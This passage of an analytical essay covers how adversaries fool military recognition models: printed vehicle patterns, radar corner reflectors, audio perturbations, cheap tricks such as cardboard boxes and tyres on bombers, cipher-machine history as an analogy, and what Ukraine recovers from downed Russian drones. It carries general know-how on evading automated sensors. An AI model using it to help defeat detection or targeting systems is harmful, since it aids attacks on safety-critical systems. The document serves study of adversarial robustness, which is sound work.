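A disguise also has to keep working as the truck moves. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern fooled the model in 99 per cent of frames, the model would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. Over ten seconds, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think this is enough for a good algorithm to plot the vehicle's track.

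The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as they note. This favours the defender, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same truck from the same angle in the same light. A success rate of 99 per cent could also mean 99 seconds in which the model finds nothing, followed by one second in which it finds the truck in every frame. In Woo and Lee's video, movement did not restore the detector's confidence, which averaged 29 per cent of normal for one moving car with a roof poster and 34 per cent for another. Isolated detections are also useful only if the model raises few false alarms, because otherwise the operator cannot tell which detection is the truck.

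### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. An enemy can alter that image with corner reflectors, metal shapes that send the pulse back towards the radar and appear as bright spots. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a one-foot-wide reflector in the centre of each vehicle, a detector's score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect.

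An attacker can place a reflector on a vehicle without knowing anything about the model. The RAND team also used the model to search for the three reflector positions that would raise its loss most. They found that reflectors work best close together near a single vehicle, which an enemy might have guessed. Retraining on images with the reflectors brought the score back to 56, and a bright spot is likely to attract attention even without retraining. But a force can retrain only after it notices the tactic, and this test used just one simple arrangement.

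Earlier simulated attacks on radar models assumed that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction and can aim his reflectors at it. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *SAIPAS* by choosing reflector positions and orientations that work across many viewing angles. When the attacker had white-box access to one radar recognition model, four simulated reflectors fooled it 69.1 per cent of the time. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system, so its difficulty in the field remains unmeasured.

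RAND's last test concerned speech, which armed forces intercept in quantities too large for human listeners. Zhang and colleagues used a published white-box method that adds barely audible static to a recording. In their example, a listener hears "we plan on retreating" but the model transcribes it as "continue forward". They then tried the method on a model that identifies speakers, using recordings of Mandarin speakers. The model's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 70. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent, and slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32. The comparison is a little unfair to the white-box method, because they had computed its static against a transcription model and then used it on a speaker-identification model. When they sent clips over a real radio link, the noise made transcription fail whether or not they had altered the clip.

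### The harder obstacle

For attackers hiding vehicles from aerial cameras, physically delivering the attack was a bigger obstacle than not knowing the model. RAND's attacker lost 10 of his 65 points when he knew nothing about the model, whereas a fully informed attacker lost nearly all of them when the camera was above 100 feet. The TNO results show that lack of knowledge can hurt an attacker much more than RAND's small test implies, at least when his surrogate model was trained on data from the wrong sensor. But even an attacker with the right weights has to put a pattern on a truck and keep it legible to a camera he does not control.

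An attacker would benefit most from knowing where the drone's camera will be. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 frames, and every one succeeded. A single decal made for all vehicles, heights and placements succeeded on only 42 per cent of the same frames. An enemy who captured a drone would get its model's weights but would not learn the next drone's flight path.

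Secrecy therefore adds little to the protection that distance already gives high-altitude surveillance. A stolen model helps an enemy more against attack drones, which have to fly down into the range where printed patterns work best, although by then the drone may already have locked on to its target.

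## How have forces fooled automated sensors so far?

The best-known deceptions of automated military sensors used cardboard, branches, tyres and paint. None required access to a neural network's weights, so an enemy commander may not need to steal a model. Practitioners infer from these cases, and from similar ones in civilian computer security, that real enemies prefer simple tricks to computed patterns.

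### Marines under a cardboard box

The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds* how Marines fooled a sensor from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises the story. The sensor was meant to warn a squad when people approached. DARPA's engineers trained it on a squad of Marines who walked around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

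The Marines knew one useful thing about the design, that the sensor had learned from people walking, because they were the people in the training data. It is hard to tell how much this helped. Somersaulting suggests that they had thought about what the sensor had never seen, but soldiers who knew nothing about the sensor might also have tried hiding under a box or disguising themselves as a tree.

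This was a small test of an immature system. Eight successes in eight attempts could come from a true success rate as low as about 70 per cent, and some of the Marines worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts. Six days of footage of one squad is also very little training data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

### Tyres on bombers

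A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels airbase with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. By October 2024, DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of the bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle. Some observers thought the tyres were shields, according to Business Insider, while others thought they were meant to confuse weapons that recognise a target by its image. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the second explanation in September 2024, telling an audience at a Washington think tank that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings.

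The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. The remark is weaker evidence than that, because she is an American official describing how models behave. It does not establish what the Russian air force intended or whether the tyres ever saved an aircraft.

If the tyres were meant to confuse weapons, the ground crews needed to know only that some incoming missiles compare what their camera sees with a stored picture of the target, which was public knowledge. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes how the Black Sea Fleet repainted its warships around the time Ukraine began firing Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile that matches images in this way. The crews blacked out large parts of each ship, very likely to break up its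 outline. Image matching does not require a trained neural network, so the tyres and the paint are evidence about automated targeting in general more than about recognition models.

The maker of an inflatable or heated decoy needs even less information. He has to know what a real vehicle looks like through an ordinary or infrared camera, and he can check the decoy with his own camera.

Moore's side could retrain its models on pictures of tyre-covered aircraft, but the enemy could then cover them with something else, as Xataka On's *Russia Has Been Camouflaging Some of Its Fighters and Bombers With Tires* points out. Each change takes the enemy a few truckloads of scrap, whereas Moore's side has to collect new images and update its weapons. Tyres work only on parked aircraft, though, because crews have to take them off before a flight. Trucks driving down a watched road need a disguise that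 stays on while they move.

### What criminals do

Civilian attackers have had more time to practise on deployed models. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied whether these attackers use the computed attacks common in the research literature. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that stemmed from such an attack. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts.

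The great majority of those pages differed from anything in the training data, much as a somersaulting Marine differs from a walking one. Apruzzese and colleagues found tactics that criminals had known for decades in a small subset of the rest. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks, gives counts that appear to come from the same pages. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 cases), blurring its logo (23) and cropping it (20).

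They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit its pages and the winner was the last, so counting queries alone would miss the extra time the winners took. Researchers rarely consider the resources an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars.

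Real attackers also have to get past defenses other than the model. Facebook's spam detection, another of the paper's case studies, has four layers, and some of its checks do not use machine learning. It delays its response, so a spammer may never learn which layer stopped him, or that a model was involved. Weapons also have layers of a kind, since an operator may also look at a truck the model missed.

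### What companies let outsiders do

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what an outsider could reach in their systems. A white-box evasion attack was possible against 4.1 per cent of the systems, and an evasion attack that did not need the model itself was possible against 34.6 per cent. The survey also compared the number of queries companies allow with the number that published black-box attacks need.

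| Queries an outsider can make | Published black-box attacks that need this many | Practitioners whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1 per cent did not answer. Companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, so most of the published attacks need a number that few companies allow. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

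The patrol drone most resembles the systems of 7.4 per cent of the sample, which let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on this situation, in which an attacker has to rely on transfer.

The 4.1 per cent figure is a poor guide to war, however. It counts access that companies knowingly give to outsiders, whereas militaries fire their weapons at enemies, who can recover and study them. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the survey covers only the channels practitioners know about and that the real threat may be higher.

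### The easier road

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use these observations to advise companies. They argue that anyone who knows everything about a victim's model probably has an easier way to do harm. For example, a criminal who could alter a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model could more simply alter the patient's record. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, similarly write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that conventional hacking of an AI system is often more practical than a computed attack on its model, if the attacker can get into the network.

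Raff and colleagues also calculate when it pays to replace an ordinary model with a robust one, which makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If every error costs the same and training is free, the two models do equally well when

z = A · p

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up. The ordinary model is assumed to fail against every attack. If it is 95 per cent accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, the robust model is worth having only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Most robust models give up far more, so a typical company should not want one.

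The same formula gives a different answer for the supply road. If one truck in three is disguised, a robust model would be worth having even if it lost almost 32 points. But p should include only the disguises that the robust model can resist, so p is effectively zero if every disguised truck is under a tarpaulin. The answer depends on how often the enemy uses each kind of disguise, which an armed force may not know until the fighting starts.

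Raff and colleagues describe their estimates as judgements about the average company and make two exceptions. Robust models become useful after a data theft, or when a company has to give its product to people who can take it apart. Their example of the second is Cylance, an antivirus program that contained a list for recognising trusted software. Anyone with a copy of the program could work out what was on the list and add the same pieces of text to a malicious file, which the program would then label harmless. The same exception covers any weapon that the enemy can recover with its model on board.

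### What cheap tricks imply for secrecy

Simple tricks weaken the case for both secrecy and white-box research. Guarding a model's weights more closely would not have stopped the Marines or the ground crews at Engels. Testers who search for the worst change within a small limit ε would not have predicted the Marines' box or the tyres at Engels either. A force that has neither secured its weights nor done white-box testing should probably start by giving inventive soldiers a week to try to get past its sensors.

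Having the model can help even an enemy who uses only simple tricks, because he can test which ones work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker who never computes a gradient can automate his guessing by making random changes and keeping whichever fools the model best. An enemy commander with the model from a crashed drone could likewise run it on photographs of a truck under fifty different loads and coverings and pick the most effective. Keeping the model secret therefore has some value even if no enemy ever prints a computed pattern, though less if most coverings would work anyway.

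Simple tricks also gradually stop working if the defender keeps retraining. Computed attacks could then become worth the effort. Early systems such as DARPA's sensor provide little evidence about that later stage.

### Why few computed attacks come to light

Apruzzese and colleagues write that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. They call the demand to prove that attackers never do so a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* draws a firmer conclusion from their work, citing the lack of recorded cases as a reason not to adopt defences.

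The phishing data is weak evidence for that conclusion because it includes only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. An attack that made the detector confidently classify a page as harmless would not have reached the human experts. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* reports that the published collection contains 100 pages. Even if those were a random sample of the uncertain pages and none contained a computed attack, up to 3 per cent of all the uncertain pages still could.

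Military evidence is scarcer, partly because there have been few automated systems to fool. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a staff-college thesis by the US Marine major Brian Strom, still described fully autonomous weapons as a surprise awaiting armies on future battlefields. It urged the United States to invest in attacks on enemy models. Strom argued that soldiers normally fire at an enemy to make him keep his head down, but that a machine feels no fear, so they will have to deceive it instead. He tested his attacks only on simulated data. His thesis still gives reason to doubt that officers will always settle for simple tricks such as tyres, because they have a motive to deceive the machines they face that criminals, who can move on to an easier victim, lack.

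Successful attacks are also unlikely to become public, because an army that has found a working disguise has good reason to keep it secret, and an army that has been fooled may not know it. Civilian reporting is poor even without military secrecy. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that there were still no practical standards for collecting AI security incidents. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but could not use the answers because they clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale.

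Even when people notice a failure, they often blame something other than an attack. An analyst who finds that a drone missed a convoy in the rain, for example, will probably blame the weather. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, found that 17.3 per cent said someone had circumvented their AI systems. Only five respondents described an attack on machine learning, and three of those were evasion attacks. One involved job applicants who gamed a recruitment system. The other two involved self-driving vehicles whose recognition errors led to dangerous routes, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused those errors on purpose.

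The absence of reports is some evidence that forces haven't used computed attacks of a kind that would be easy to see. Satellites photographed the tyres at Engels, and they could photograph a bright printed pattern covering a bomber's wings. They would be much less likely to reveal that an army had tested its tarpaulins against a captured model.

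## What do captured cipher machines show about secret designs?

Evidence about stolen AI models may stay scarce for years, but cipher machines are better documented. Enemies bought, captured and stole them for much of the twentieth century, and governments have since released enough files to compare what the machines' owners believed with what their enemies were doing.

### Enigma's three secrets

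The German navy adopted the Enigma machine in 1926 and the army soon followed, as Ratcliff recounts in *Delusions of Intelligence*. It looked like a portable typewriter with a lamp for each letter instead of typebars. Pressing a key sent current through three wired drums to a fixed reflector, then back through the three wired drums by another route to light the lamp of the enciphered letter. The right-hand drum moved one place with every key press, so the same key usually lit a different lamp the next time.

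Marian Rejewski, the Polish mathematician who broke the military Enigma, counted three secrets in it. The first was the wiring inside the drums. It was the same in every military machine, of which there were an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 in wartime, because any unit had to be able to write to any other. The second was the daily key, which set the order and position of the drums and the pairs of letters that a plugboard swapped. The third was the message key, three letters that the operator chose for each message.

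According to Rejewski, in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, the Germans accepted that an enemy might capture a machine, but believed he could read nothing without the key. The drums alone had 105,456 possible settings. Swapping six pairs of letters on the plugboard multiplied that by about 100 billion, to roughly 10¹⁶. So the Germans already assumed, as Kerckhoffs recommended, that the enemy might know the machine's design.

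### How the Poles worked out the wiring

Around the end of 1927 a parcel from Germany arrived at Warsaw customs, and a German firm's representative demanded it back so insistently that the officials became suspicious. The Polish Cipher Bureau opened it over a weekend, studied the commercial Enigma inside and repacked it, and later bought one legally. But the military machine had different wiring, and Polish attempts to break the first German army messages sent with it, in July 1928, failed.

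Rejewski began work on the problem in autumn 1932. Because radio reception was unreliable, German operators enciphered the three-letter message key twice at the start of each message. The first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. If one message had d in first place and v in fourth, and another had v in first place and p in fourth, he could write the chain d, v, p and continue until it came back to d. About 60 messages from one day gave him all the chains. With these chains and a guess that many operators would choose keys such as aaa, he could work out the day's message keys without knowing the wiring or the daily key.

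He then had six equations, one for each of the six letters. The first was

A = S H P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

Each symbol is a rearrangement of the alphabet, and the formula follows the path of the current from the key to the lamp. S is the plugboard, H the connection between the plugboard and the drums, P a turn of one place, N the wiring of the right-hand drum, and Q everything beyond that drum. The sign ⁻¹ marks a rearrangement run backwards. Rejewski knew A and P but not S, H, N or Q.

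Rejewski could remove the plugboard, S, from his equations because of a spy. *The Polish Codebreakers* describes how Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher office, began selling documents to French intelligence in 1931. The French passed on the daily keys for September and October 1932, which had expired by the time Rejewski used them but still gave him S. For H, he copied the commercial machine, which connected its contacts in keyboard order. This mistake wasted so much time that the bureau nearly dropped the work. He then guessed that the military machine used alphabetical order, and this gave him the wiring of the right-hand drum. September and October fell in different quarters, when different drums sat on the right, so the same method gave him the wiring of a second drum, and the rest followed easily.

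Rejewski called the documents "the decisive factor". He thought another route existed in theory, but it was so laborious that his superiors might have given up before it succeeded. Keeping the wiring secret therefore protected German messages from the Poles for about four and a half years, and it held up the British for longer. When the two countries' codebreakers met in July 1939, Dillwyn Knox, a British cryptologist, first asked how H was connected. Rejewski believed that not knowing this had stopped the British.

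*Origins of the Enigma* points out that finding the wiring was only the first half of the job, because the Germans kept changing the daily key. The plugboard accounted for nearly all of the 10¹⁶ combinations, but it changed only the letters in Rejewski's chains, not the chains' lengths. The Poles could therefore record the lengths for all 105,456 drum settings on cards and look up each day's pattern. The card index took more than a year to build and cut the search for a daily key to 10 or 15 minutes.

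In November 1937, just as the index was ready, the Germans replaced the reflecting drum. The Poles had to reconstruct the new drum and start the index again. Even so, over two weeks early in 1938, they deciphered 75 per cent of the Enigma messages they intercepted.

### Codebooks from the sea

By early 1941 the British had broken some naval Enigma messages, so they evidently knew how the machine worked. They lacked current keys and often a crib, a guess at a message's original text that lets a codebreaker search for the key. U-boats abbreviated their weather reports with a codebook before enciphering them. A codebreaker who had the same book and could read weather reports in a weaker German cipher had a good source of cribs.

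Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, noticed that the Germans issued the U-boats' codebooks to unprotected trawlers that reported the weather. The Royal Navy boarded one, the München, on 7 May 1941 and another, the Lauenburg, on 28 June, and sank both. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, the German navy presumed the ships had been lost at sea. Between the two raids, on 9 May, British sailors boarded the submarine U-110 and took its Enigma machine and books before it sank under tow. The documents helped codebreakers solve a reserve cipher that German crews worked by hand.

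Bletchley Park used the keys from the weather ships to read the main naval cipher without delay in June and July, and the Admiralty steered convoys around the U-boats. The keys were useless after those months, but the British could still read U-boat traffic until 1 February 1942, when the Germans introduced a new key for that traffic. According to the Naval Historical Review, prompt and regular reading did not resume until December. Sinkings passed 100 ships a month in the summer of 1942, though German success against British naval ciphers also contributed.

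The U-boats' new key was used with a four-rotor version of the machine. *Capturing the Enigma*, a student history project, reports that materials for this version came from the capture of another submarine, U-559, in 1942. The source is weak, but the recovery in December is consistent with its account. Afterwards the Allies read naval Enigma almost continuously.

### Why German reviews found nothing wrong

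The German navy reviewed its cipher security in October 1941 and found no problems, according to a bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies. The Naval Submarine League describes what appears to be the same review. The staff knew that the British had captured a supply ship, the Gedania, and claimed to have captured the submarine U-570 intact, so they accepted that the enemy might hold a machine. But the cryptographers assumed that both radio crews had found time to destroy the most important codebooks. They judged the cipher safe because the enemy would lack those books and the key changed every day.

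This reasoning about lost keys was sound, but it relied on guesses about how frightened crews had behaved. It also considered only recent captures, although Schmidt had given away the wiring about ten years earlier by selling documents. His sale left no captured ship or missing machine to alert the Germans.

German cryptographers seem to have disagreed about Enigma. Chris Intel Corner (2014), a blog on wartime codebreaking, notes that opinions differed between the army, navy, air force and high command, and that historians had yet to study the relevant files in detail. Accounts of 1943 also conflict. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, reports that the Germans took little action after an agent inside the US Navy warned them that August that the Americans were reading Enigma. *Der Fall Wicher*, an article since declassified by the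 US National Security Agency, describes a crisis, followed by many changes to the machine and a ban on using it to send secret information or operational orders.

Even in this second account, the Germans suspected traitors or stolen keys and kept their confidence in a teleprinter cipher that the Allies were also reading. German codemakers did not accept that the Allies had broken Enigma until Britain announced it in 1974. They had reason to suspect betrayal, since Schmidt had betrayed them, but they expected any damage to end when they changed the keys. They had counted the possible keys correctly but underestimated what a competent attacker could do without trying them all. Inventors of machine-learning defences made a similar mistake when they tested them against weak attacks.

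### A stolen truck in Colmar

The American SIGABA also used removable wired drums, but it moved them in a complicated pattern that looked random. NSA's *SIGABA/ECM* (2021) describes it as the only machine system of the Second World War that no enemy broke. American forces had well over 10,000 of them by the end of the war, according to Crypto Museum, an online collection.

Early in 1945 thieves took a 2½-ton army truck from a street in Colmar, in eastern France. It was carrying a SIGABA and its keying documents, locked in safes. NSA's *Colmar Incident* recounts that Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking headquarters, learned only on 10 February which systems the loss affected. Without waiting to find out who had the truck, the Army suspended every affected system in the theatre, issued new material to the holders and used couriers more. In March searchers found the safes unopened, dumped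 in rivers and streams. The thieves had wanted the truck and had not known what was in it, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cryptologic Bytes* (2025).

After the theft, the Army assumed that the enemy had everything and replaced it, although SIGABA was the only highly secure American cipher system available to its units in Europe. The German navy, by contrast, had two possible captures to consider and assumed that the crews had destroyed the books. The theft did not test how SIGABA would have held up in German hands, because nobody opened the safes.

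The NSA is often said to assume that the Kremlin gets the first copy of every new machine. That claim is second-hand, but the agency's training lectures, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), describe a practice close to it. The agency replaced most keys and codes every 24 hours and gave separate codes to groups that had no need to talk to each other. If an artillery unit in the Pacific lost its code, units in Europe could keep using theirs.

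In a second volume, Boak (1981) writes that American designers had long assumed that hostile codebreakers were at least as good as their own. They fixed any weakness they could, even without evidence that an enemy was exploiting it. By 1981 the agency could not afford to fix everything, so it was shifting money towards countering threats, meaning proven enemy capabilities, intentions or successes. Boak approved of the change, and today's practitioners make much the same argument about recognition models.

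His own example from Vietnam suggests that such proof can come late. American monitoring teams repeatedly showed that outsiders could exploit the troops' unprotected radio talk. Sceptics answered that the enemy were not listening, then that they could not follow the jargon, and finally that they could not react in time. The evidence that overcame these objections took years to gather and ended with the capture of a whole enemy listening unit. Its logs held thousands of transcribed American messages, and its operators had broken the troops' home-made codes as they listened. Even then little changed, because the troops disliked the secure radio equipment.

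### USS Pueblo and John Walker

North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. NSA (1969) lists what the ship should have had aboard, including two KW-7 machines for enciphering teletype, seven maintenance manuals, and key lists for January, February and March. American officials first presumed that the crew had removed or destroyed what regulations required, but learned otherwise after North Korea released the crew that December. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) describes an assessment that the ship had carried 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment, and that the enemy may have obtained up to 80 per cent of them. The crew had destroyed only 5 per cent of the electronic equipment beyond use.

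Some expired key material was still aboard, so investigators had to treat messages from November and December 1967 as compromised too. Nobody had reviewed those messages at the time of the seizure because everyone assumed the keys were gone, a mistake that lasted about a year.

Losing the machines should have done little lasting harm, because the KW-7 followed Kerckhoffs's principle, as Crypto Museum explains. The last key list the ship was meant to carry expired at the end of March. But John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, had begun spying for the Soviet Union in December 1967. Station HYPO reports that he left a package of KW-7 keys at a hiding place in Virginia early in January, weeks before North Korea took the ship.

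The claim that the Soviets also got the Pueblo's machines is an inference. Crypto Museum considers it logical to assume that North Korea passed on the KW-7, while Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) says only that the Soviets possibly had access to the equipment. If they had it, they could read the traffic much as the intended recipients did, for as long as they kept receiving new keys. Walker recruited his son, his brother and a friend, and the ring supplied secrets for 17 years until his ex-wife told the FBI.

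Boak wrote that only an undiscovered penetration could do catastrophic damage to American communications security. When the agency issued the revised lectures in 1973, Walker had been selling keys for more than five years. The agency did know its keys were exposed. Boak reports that it generally preferred networks of 250 to 400 key holders, but that one KW-7 system had 4,900 copies of its key in circulation. The agency also developed radios that could receive new keys over the air, and some of Boak's colleagues recalled that the aim was to stop insiders from stealing printed lists. Users had spent forty years learning to lock keys away, so they wiped the radios every night and reloaded them by hand each morning. The planners had hoped one loading device would serve ten or more machines, but orders came to about one for every three.

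### What carries over to a recognition model

Design secrecy did delay codebreakers. It held up the Poles for years at the start and made more work for them when the Germans changed the reflecting drum. Keeping a recognition model's weights secret could delay an enemy in the same way, but it would be risky to plan on a particular length of delay, because a designer cannot know how soon an opponent will think of an obvious guess. The British were stuck on the entry wiring, H, until 1939 because they had not guessed that it was in alphabetical order, and Knox was furious when he learned how simple it was.

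The weights, like the drum wiring, are also identical in every copy. If the drone's makers started from a public network, that network resembles the commercial Enigma. An attacker can learn the general design from it, but he may lose time, as Rejewski did, by assuming that the makers kept every detail.

The analogy is weaker because cipher machines have replaceable keys. After the Pueblo's capture, the Americans could protect new messages by issuing new keys for the same machines, and this would have worked if Walker had not been selling keys to the Soviets. A captured recognition model has no key to change, so the enemy can use it immediately. But stolen keys also let the enemy read messages it had recorded earlier, whereas a stolen model does no harm to past flights. The model also becomes less useful to the enemy once the force retires it, although disguises that also fool its replacement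 remain useful.

A codebreaker with the right key could safely read every message in that key from his desk, and he knew he had succeeded when German words appeared. An enemy commander with the right model weights gets no such confirmation from the road, so a stolen model reveals less than a stolen cipher key, at least where the cameras stay at high altitude.

Frequent losses make a model harder to manage, though. The US Army could suspend its ciphers across a theatre after Colmar because losing a SIGABA was a rare emergency. A force that flies attack drones loses them every day. It cannot withdraw its model after each loss, and keeping spare models ready reduced accuracy in RAND's test.

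## What can an enemy recover from a downed drone or missile?

Both sides in Ukraine collect the other's wrecked drones and take them apart. On 24 August 2026 the New York Times published an unusually detailed account of what Ukrainian investigators had found inside one type of Russian drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times investigation, describes a 6 July attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia in which a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three people at a petrol station. It flew in a group of about six that gave off no radio signals, and the wrecks had cameras but no antennas. Ukrainian officials concluded that an operator had sent the drone towards the petrol station and let it choose its own final target, such as a propane tank.

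Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the wrecks, a small computer for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the data on it was not encrypted. Their experts could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of objects its makers had trained it to attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, modules from intact test drones were not encrypted either, so this was probably the makers' normal practice and not one unit's oversight.

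These claims come from one side in the war, and outsiders have confirmed only some of them. The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. The article does not show the drone that killed the three people, and nobody outside Ukraine has publicly confirmed the data.

No official quoted in these accounts mentions the model's weights. The drone probably carried them, since it had no radio link and had to run its whole network on board. Anyone who could read its maps could probably have copied the model too, but Ukraine has not said whether it did so or tested disguises on a copy. By late August, the city's defences included plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The defenders could have got this idea from the target list or from seeing what the drones dived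 at, but with the weights they could also have checked which angles worked.

### From the wreck to the model

To get a model from a wreck, an enemy needs a computer that survived the crash, readable storage, and enough understanding of the software to run the network or build a surrogate. Surviving computers are not rare. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites about 2,200 launches of one version of the Molniya drone in September 2025. If only one in a hundred landed without exploding, Ukraine could have recovered 22 that month.

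Russian engineers seem to expect Ukraine to study their downed weapons. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes an unnamed government institution where specialists dismantle Russian weapons. In its stairwell hangs a complete Geran-3, a jet-powered attack drone that ran out of fuel and landed in sand. Somebody had written "greetings to Serhii from the engineers" on its body, probably for Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official who publishes findings from wrecks.

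The specialists photograph and document each drone, map its internal systems, trace the parts to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. The V2U, a Russian drone that searches for a target and dives on it, also carries a Jetson Orin. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate found a 128-gigabyte drive that it thought held terrain images. The software can reveal more than the parts. According to CSIS, recovered software suggested that Russia was working on a cargo version, and the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a public object detector.

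If the V2U does use YOLOv5, an enemy can download the same architecture and train a surrogate model on his own pictures of trucks, even if he never extracts the V2U's weights. But the identification is uncertain, because CSIS also writes that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category, whereas YOLOv5 normally gives every object it finds a category.

The public evidence on two other Russian weapons, the Lancet and the S-71M, covers only hardware. UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* (2026) reports that the HUR identified 62 electronic components in the Lancet and the Scalpel, two attack drones that operators steer in real time. The agency said that the Lancet's makers were trying to add autonomous guidance with Jetson-based modules. In August 2026 it reported a Jetson Orin in the S-71M, a new cruise missile. The part dated from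 March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the agency said only that the computer may have been for AI guidance. A Jetson can run many kinds of program, so finding one does not establish what the weapon used it for.

The enemy also has to recover a version that carries a recognition model. CSIS describes the ordinary Molniya as following whatever high-contrast object its operator has selected, without classifying it. A wreck of that version contains no such model, although it looks much like the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia.

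### Russian claims about the Hornet

Russia also has wrecks to study, including those of the Hornet, an American-made drone. Ukraine uses it against trucks on the roads to Crimea, a real counterpart to the hypothetical supply road. The Czech news report *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym* (Aktuálně.cz) states that Russian analysts have fully analysed shot-down Hornets and still cannot jam them. The drone's control signal uses the same frequencies as the Russian army's own radios, so jamming it would cut off Russian units as well. If the report is accurate, the Hornet's radio link meets Kerckhoffs's standard without any secret, because the enemy knows how it works but would do itself too much harm by blocking it. A recognition model would have that kind of protection only if disguising trucks did the enemy more harm than losing them.

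The Russian claims about the Hornet's software are less well supported. In Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели* (2026), a Russian regional news report, the air-defence commentator Yuri Knutov claims that Russian forces used electronic warfare to land a Hornet undamaged. He says engineers found software that normally selects tanks and armoured vehicles but, when the battery is nearly empty, looks for something to destroy along with the drone and may choose buses or ambulances. The report gives no evidence beyond his word, and Russia benefits from accusing Ukraine of programming attacks on ambulances.

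Other Russian and Czech reports conflict on basic facts. Lenta.ru's *В американских дронах нашли чипы из смартфонов* (2026) quotes a Russian maker of drone detectors as saying that the Hornet's vision runs on a Qualcomm chip found in most popular smartphones, but Aktuálně.cz says the Russian analysts found military components and no cheap civilian ones. The detector company calls the drone's vision software PRISMA, whereas Newsbash uses that name for a platform that shows Ukrainian commanders drone routes and targets.

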